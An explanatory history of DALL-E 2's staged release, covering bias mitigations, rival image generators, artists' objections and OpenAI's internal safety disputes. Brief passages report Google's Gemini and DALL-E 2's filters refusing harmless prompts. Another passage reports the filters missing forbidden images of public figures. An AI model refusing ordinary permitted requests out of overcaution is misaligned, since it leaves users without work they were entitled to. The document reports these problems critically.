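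These numbers seem inconsistent with OpenAI's description of prompt insertion. Weights based on the world's population should have made about half of the people women. Added words would usually have worked, since *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) found that when an occupational prompt specified a gender, only 5% of DALL-E 2's images showed the opposite one. So OpenAI probably added no words to most of the audit's prompts. Luccioni and colleagues used the programming interface, where OpenAI may not have applied the technique, but they had no way to check. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well prompt insertion worked when it was on, but they do show that months after the announcement, a customer could still get portraits of workers who were mostly men.

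### Later image generators

OpenAI was more open about DALL-E 3, which it released in October 2023 inside its chatbot, ChatGPT. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT rewrote users' requests into more detailed prompts, and that OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that these prompts described more varied people. It also says that rewriting can change the meaning of a request. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human features to nonhuman things.

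The tuning raised the system's score on OpenAI's own test from 60.8 to 64.0. A second rewriting step would have raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI left it out after weighing the delay and the effect on users. The scores are useful only for comparing versions and do not measure how often the system got a prompt right.

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI also loosened the broad filters that removed sexual and violent images from its training data and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly because the old filters had removed so many pictures of women. In early tests, the people in DALL-E 3's images tended to be white, young and female, whereas those in DALL-E 2's had mostly been men.

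Google had the opposite problem with its chatbot Gemini in February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) described public anger over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google paused the image feature three weeks after its launch. In the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) said that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

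Google did not say whether it had added words to prompts. But OpenAI's 2022 rule had the same weakness, because a prompt can imply a person's race without stating it. A request for a Viking mentions no race, and a system that responds to every such prompt by choosing a race to reflect the world's population will get the history wrong.

By 2026 OpenAI was also checking finished images, which DALL-E 2's filters had not done at launch. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test with 3,112 prompts written to produce forbidden images. The model made 685 forbidden images. The check on prompts caught 529, and the check on finished images caught another 129, leaving 27 that a user would have seen. Checking only the prompts would have missed 156 of the forbidden images, or about 23%.

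OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 1.09% of such prompts led to a forbidden image reaching the user in the next version, compared with 1.64% in the previous one. This difference could be due to chance. OpenAI marks the images with an invisible watermark and a record of their origin, instead of DALL-E 2's coloured squares. Neither system card reports a test for demographic bias.

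## Rival image generators, artists' objections and the decisions inside OpenAI

OpenAI's safeguards covered only its own system. By 28 September 2022, when anyone could sign up for DALL-E 2, people could also make pictures from written descriptions with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Google had shown a similar model but refused to release it.

| System and developer | Date in 2022 | Access | Reason the developer gave |
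|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | 6 April to 28 September | Chosen users, then a waitlist, then anyone | Learning from use and improving safeguards between stages |
| Imagen (Google) | May | No public access | Concern about bias, harassment and misinformation |
| Midjourney (Midjourney) | July | Anyone, through the chat app Discord | People want to make things together |
| Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | Late August | Anyone could download the model | Developers should trust users |

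### Three alternatives to a staged release

Google described Imagen in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), within two months of DALL-E 2's announcement. Imagen interprets the prompt with a language model trained only on text, then generates the picture with diffusion models. Google's researchers found that enlarging the language model improved the pictures much more than enlarging the image model did. In side-by-side comparisons on Google's own test, people preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for both image quality and fit to the prompt.

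The Washington Post's *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2022) reported that Google would not release Imagen's code or model, or offer a public demonstration. OpenAI had listed much the same risks but gave a small group of users access to DALL-E 2. Google's choice prevented misuse of Imagen itself, but competitors could still learn from Google's paper on Imagen which part of such a system was most worth enlarging.

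Midjourney was a ten-person lab. Its founder, David Holz, told The Verge that it ran on Discord because "people want to make things together". Users typed prompts into a shared channel, where others could see the results. Holz described Midjourney's content limit to The Washington Post as "PG-13", while OpenAI told its users to keep images "G-rated".

The shared channels let users report bad images, but they also showed those images to everyone else. In July one user complained of finding child sexual abuse images in the community feed, and wrote that Midjourney had dealt with the images after he reported them. Midjourney had 40 moderators, only some of them paid, for a Discord server that had reached its limit of 2 million members, or one moderator for every 50,000 members. Holz said there had been few incidents given the number of users.

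Stability AI went furthest by letting people download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computers. Emad Mostaque, who led the project, told The Washington Post that restrictions like OpenAI's were part of a "paternalistic approach of not trusting users". Within weeks, users had made degrading images of the climate activist Greta Thunberg. Mostaque replied that people who used such tools unethically should take personal responsibility, and noted that his company had released software to block unsafe images. But someone running a private copy could leave that software out, and Stability AI could not cut off their access by suspending an account.

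There is mixed evidence for The Washington Post's claim that DALL-E 2 "triggered an explosion" of text-to-image generators, as OpenAI had warned it might. Google and Meta were already developing similar systems, so DALL-E 2 may have hurried their announcements but did not give them the idea. Researchers had published latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, in December 2021, four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. OpenAI contributed more directly through CLIP, which it had released openly in January 2021 and which the first version of Stable Diffusion used to interpret prompts. DALL-E 2's publicity may still have brought its rivals users and money.

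### Whether competition ended the waitlist

OpenAI gave only safety reasons for removing the waitlist. In its September announcement, it wrote that lessons from real use had improved its safety systems, "making wider availability possible today". It said its filters had become better at rejecting sexual and violent requests, and that it had new ways to detect and stop misuse. OpenAI did not publish error rates from before or after these changes.

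The Washington Post published less reassuring tests on the day the waitlist ended. Its reporter had uploaded and edited well-known pictures of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, although OpenAI prohibited images of public figures. The system had also produced realistic pictures of Black Lives Matter protesters breaking down the gates of the White House. At the reporter's request, Abran Maldonado, an artist who worked as a community liaison for OpenAI, made a picture of the Capitol protest of 6 January 2021. He thought it broke the rules, but he received no warning. The tests were too few to show how often the filters failed, but they showed that the filters could miss famous faces and plainly political scenes, which should have been among the easier violations to catch.

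The best evidence that competition influenced OpenAI comes from Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, who told Vox that some researchers had been excited to release DALL-E 2 because "they were seeing that others were catching up". But he was explaining the first preview in the spring, when about 400 people had access, not OpenAI's decision to drop the waitlist in September.

The argument that OpenAI acted for competitive reasons in September relies mostly on timing. OpenAI removed the waitlist about a month after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, speculated that OpenAI "could be trying to get some attention back", but suggested in the same article that OpenAI might simply have thought the system was stable enough.

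OpenAI sped up admissions well before Stable Diffusion appeared. In May it admitted at most 1,000 people a week. From 20 July, when it announced a million invitations, it admitted an average of roughly 150,000 a week. So if a rival changed OpenAI's plans, the more important change probably came in July, and Midjourney is a likelier cause than Stable Diffusion.

The order of events in July is unclear, however. VentureBeat dates Midjourney's open beta to the middle of the month, before OpenAI's announcement. The Decoder's *Midjourney* dates it to the week after the announcement and describes Midjourney as "following suit". Midjourney may have held a short trial before a lasting opening, since Vice quotes a message in which Holz offered to open the beta to everyone for 24 hours. Either way, OpenAI would have needed time to prepare prices, payments and a million invitations, so it had probably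 decided on its own beta before Midjourney opened.

Competition could also have changed the safety argument. Once anyone could download Stable Diffusion, which had fewer restrictions, keeping people on OpenAI's waitlist prevented less harm. A company that cared only about safety might therefore have opened DALL-E 2 sooner than it had planned. But every developer can use this reasoning, and each release then makes the next one easier to justify.

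Vox made a similar objection in April, arguing that companies should not treat a rival's release as inevitable. It reported several proposals for changing the incentives from Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees. Governments could pay for computing power so that academic researchers, who have less reason to rush out a product, could run large experiments. Canada already had a national service that coordinated researchers' access to computing power. Governments could also turn voluntary good practice into standards and laws, though developers still had no common standards for measuring and reducing their models' risks. Maarten Sap, one of OpenAI's outside testers, told The Washington Post that whether OpenAI had acted responsibly was the wrong question when the United States had so little law on harmful uses.

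Competition probably influenced the pace of the release somewhat, since a senior employee acknowledged that it mattered at the start and the pressure grew after that. But no public evidence shows that OpenAI moved the September date because of a rival. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish its plans from before August or the safety target it wanted to reach before opening the system.

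### What artists objected to

Artists could not find out whether OpenAI had used their pictures. Parmy Olson writes in *Hello, ChatGPT*, a chapter of her book *Supremacy* (2024), that OpenAI withheld details of the training data, saying they would help bad actors copy the model. When DALL-E 2 imitated Picasso, people could reasonably infer that the data included his work, but imitations of a little-known illustrator were much harder to recognise. Artists who did not know their work had been used could hardly refuse permission or ask for payment.

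The objection became stronger in July, when the paid beta let users sell their images. Both OpenAI and its customers could now earn money from a system that depended on other people's pictures. Until then, users could not legitimately compete with illustrators for paid work. The uses OpenAI listed, such as children's books and newsletter art, are jobs that illustrators do.

The best-known example was Greg Rutkowski, a Polish digital artist who paints dragons and wizards. He found that his name had become one of the most popular prompts in Stable Diffusion, a rival to DALL-E 2. Olson explains that this threatened his income because a client who could generate a picture in his style might see no reason to hire him. A similar argument broke out in August, when a picture made with Midjourney won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair.

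DALL-E 2's users also named artists in their prompts. In *Creative Explorations with DALL-E 2* (2022), Aaron Hertzmann describes trying to make a picture of a colleague with a robot arm pouring her coffee. The model mixed up the parts of the scene, sometimes giving the woman robot arms or a third arm. Hertzmann tried a range of visual styles, partly because OpenAI did not then allow users to share realistic faces, a rule meant to prevent deception. He found that changing the artist named in the prompt also changed the content of the picture.

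Some artists welcomed these systems. A small community had been making art with neural networks for years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Give this AI a few words of description* (2022), and many of their pictures looked almost real apart from odd distortions of space. OpenAI credited artists with inspiring outpainting and a feature for organising images into collections. When the beta launched, its offer of subsidised access for artists who needed financial help was only a form for registering interest.

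These replies show that DALL-E 2 was useful to artists who chose to use it, but they do not help an artist who wanted nothing to do with the system and whose work OpenAI had used without asking. Cheaper access is also poor compensation for someone losing commissions to the same tool. OpenAI's work on removing near-duplicates addressed a narrower complaint, that the model might reproduce a particular picture. Rutkowski's complaint would still apply even if no generated image matched any of his paintings, and copyright gives him limited help because it generally does not protect style.

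The main lawsuits over image generators were against OpenAI's rivals. In January 2023 three artists sued Stability AI and Midjourney in a federal court in California, and Rutkowski later joined the case. In August 2024 the judge let the central copyright claims proceed, but the case had not gone to trial by the end of 2025. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London and lost most of its case in November 2025. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training happened in Britain, so the court did not decide whether a company may train on pictures without permission. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over images of their characters.

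### The dispute inside OpenAI

In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues, who had left OpenAI over safety, announced Anthropic. Amodei distrusted Sam Altman, partly because he thought Altman had not been open about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, according to *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. New recruits then joined the OpenAI employees who worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. People in this movement spoke of "acceleration risk", the danger of setting off a race that makes AI advance too fast to control. On that view, an image generator that did no direct harm could still be dangerous if it impressed enough competitors to start such a race.

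A summary of *Empire of AI* describes the argument inside OpenAI over DALL-E 2. The Applied teams, which turned research into products, wanted to release it because they thought OpenAI could learn about harms only from real use and had to keep up with a fast-moving industry. The safety teams replied that OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, required more caution than an ordinary start-up would show. Applied staff could point to user growth and revenue as evidence, while safety staff often had to defend a delay by describing harms that had not happened yet.

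According to this account, Altman encouraged both sides, agreeing with safety staff that OpenAI was investing too little in caution while urging the product teams to keep moving. Mira Murati, then head of research, worked out a compromise to release DALL-E 2 as a "low-key research preview". This gave the safety teams restrictions and a launch that looked less commercial, while the Applied teams got public attention and a chance to learn from users.

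Murati's role remains unconfirmed. The summary does not identify anyone from either team or include a date or written terms for the agreement. Olson attributes the same phrase, "low-key research preview", to OpenAI's leaders when they launched ChatGPT that November. They may have used it twice, or one account may be wrong about which product the phrase described. DALL-E 2's launch was also small because outside testers had recommended that and OpenAI's strategy already called for it.

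Murati's public statements fit the account. Like Altman, she told reporters that OpenAI had kept the ability to generate faces to learn how to do it safely. She added in The Washington Post that the company had let users share such faces from June partly because it felt confident that it could step in if something went wrong. This was a middle position between banning faces and allowing everything, but Murati was chief technology officer by then and would probably have defended the company's policy whether or not she had negotiated it.

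Fortune (2024) reported that Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and a more eager commercial team. Its example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 after giving staff nine days to test its safety. This makes it more plausible that she played a similar role in 2022, but it is not evidence that she did.

The *Empire of AI* summary also describes fights over sexual images in the training data. It criticises OpenAI for often accepting such images and relying on filters and human reviewers to deal with the results. The criticism is only partly true of DALL-E 2, because OpenAI removed the most explicit images before training it. It fits DALL-E 3 better, because OpenAI loosened its broad training-data filters for that model.

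### What carried over to ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot built on its language model GPT-3.5, on 30 November 2022, nine weeks after removing DALL-E 2's waitlist. Olson reports that rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic had made OpenAI feel more competitive, and that managers told staff in early November that they would launch one within weeks. The *Empire of AI* summary also says executives rushed the launch to avoid losing the initiative. There is therefore more direct testimony that competition influenced the launch of ChatGPT than that it influenced the end of the DALL-E 2 waitlist.

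OpenAI also called ChatGPT a "research preview", but did not release it in stages. DALL-E 2 had taken 25 weeks to go from a few hundred users to open sign-up, whereas ChatGPT was free and open to the public on its first day. Some employees were uncomfortable with the speed, and many people at the company, including some who worked on safety, did not know about the launch, according to Olson. Altman argued that hundreds of staff had already tested the chatbot and that the public needed to get used to AI gradually. He treated ChatGPT as a gentle introduction to GPT-4, the stronger model OpenAI was preparing.

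OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, even though DALL-E 2 had drawn 1.5 million users while it still had a waitlist. More than a million people used ChatGPT that week. DALL-E 2 had taken over four months to reach a million users, and OpenAI had been able to slow its growth by sending fewer invitations. OpenAI had no such control over ChatGPT's growth, and its safety staff struggled to monitor the traffic for abuse.

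Both products also involved a choice between refusing too much and allowing too much. DALL-E 2's customers complained about filters that blocked harmless prompts. ChatGPT's researchers found that a more cautious version declined questions it could answer correctly, so they chose a more confident one that sometimes stated falsehoods. Almost any system that can refuse a request has the same problem, so the similarity does not show that the researchers had learned this from DALL-E 2.

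In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI credited lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, its text and programming models, for the chatbot's safeguards, but did not credit DALL-E 2. That makes sense, since much of the work on DALL-E 2 concerned faces, uploaded photographs and the content of training images, which were irrelevant to a text chatbot.

The better-supported connection between DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT is commercial. OpenAI had mostly sold its earlier models to developers and, according to the *Empire of AI* summary, saw DALL-E 2 as a chance to deal with the public directly. Murati managed both DALL-E and ChatGPT, according to Fortune. OpenAI therefore had some experience of running a popular website, handling public attention and banning accounts before it released ChatGPT. The summary's description of DALL-E 2 as a rehearsal for ChatGPT is partly hindsight, because OpenAI's staff did not expect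 ChatGPT to become a major product.

OpenAI returned to a slower release in September 2025 with Sora 2, a model that makes videos with sound. Its app was invitation-only at first, and OpenAI restricted uploads of pictures of realistic people, much as it had in DALL-E 2's beta. People who wanted to appear in videos first had to record themselves in the app, and could then choose who could use their likeness. OpenAI had only required DALL-E 2's users to promise that the person in an uploaded photograph had consented.
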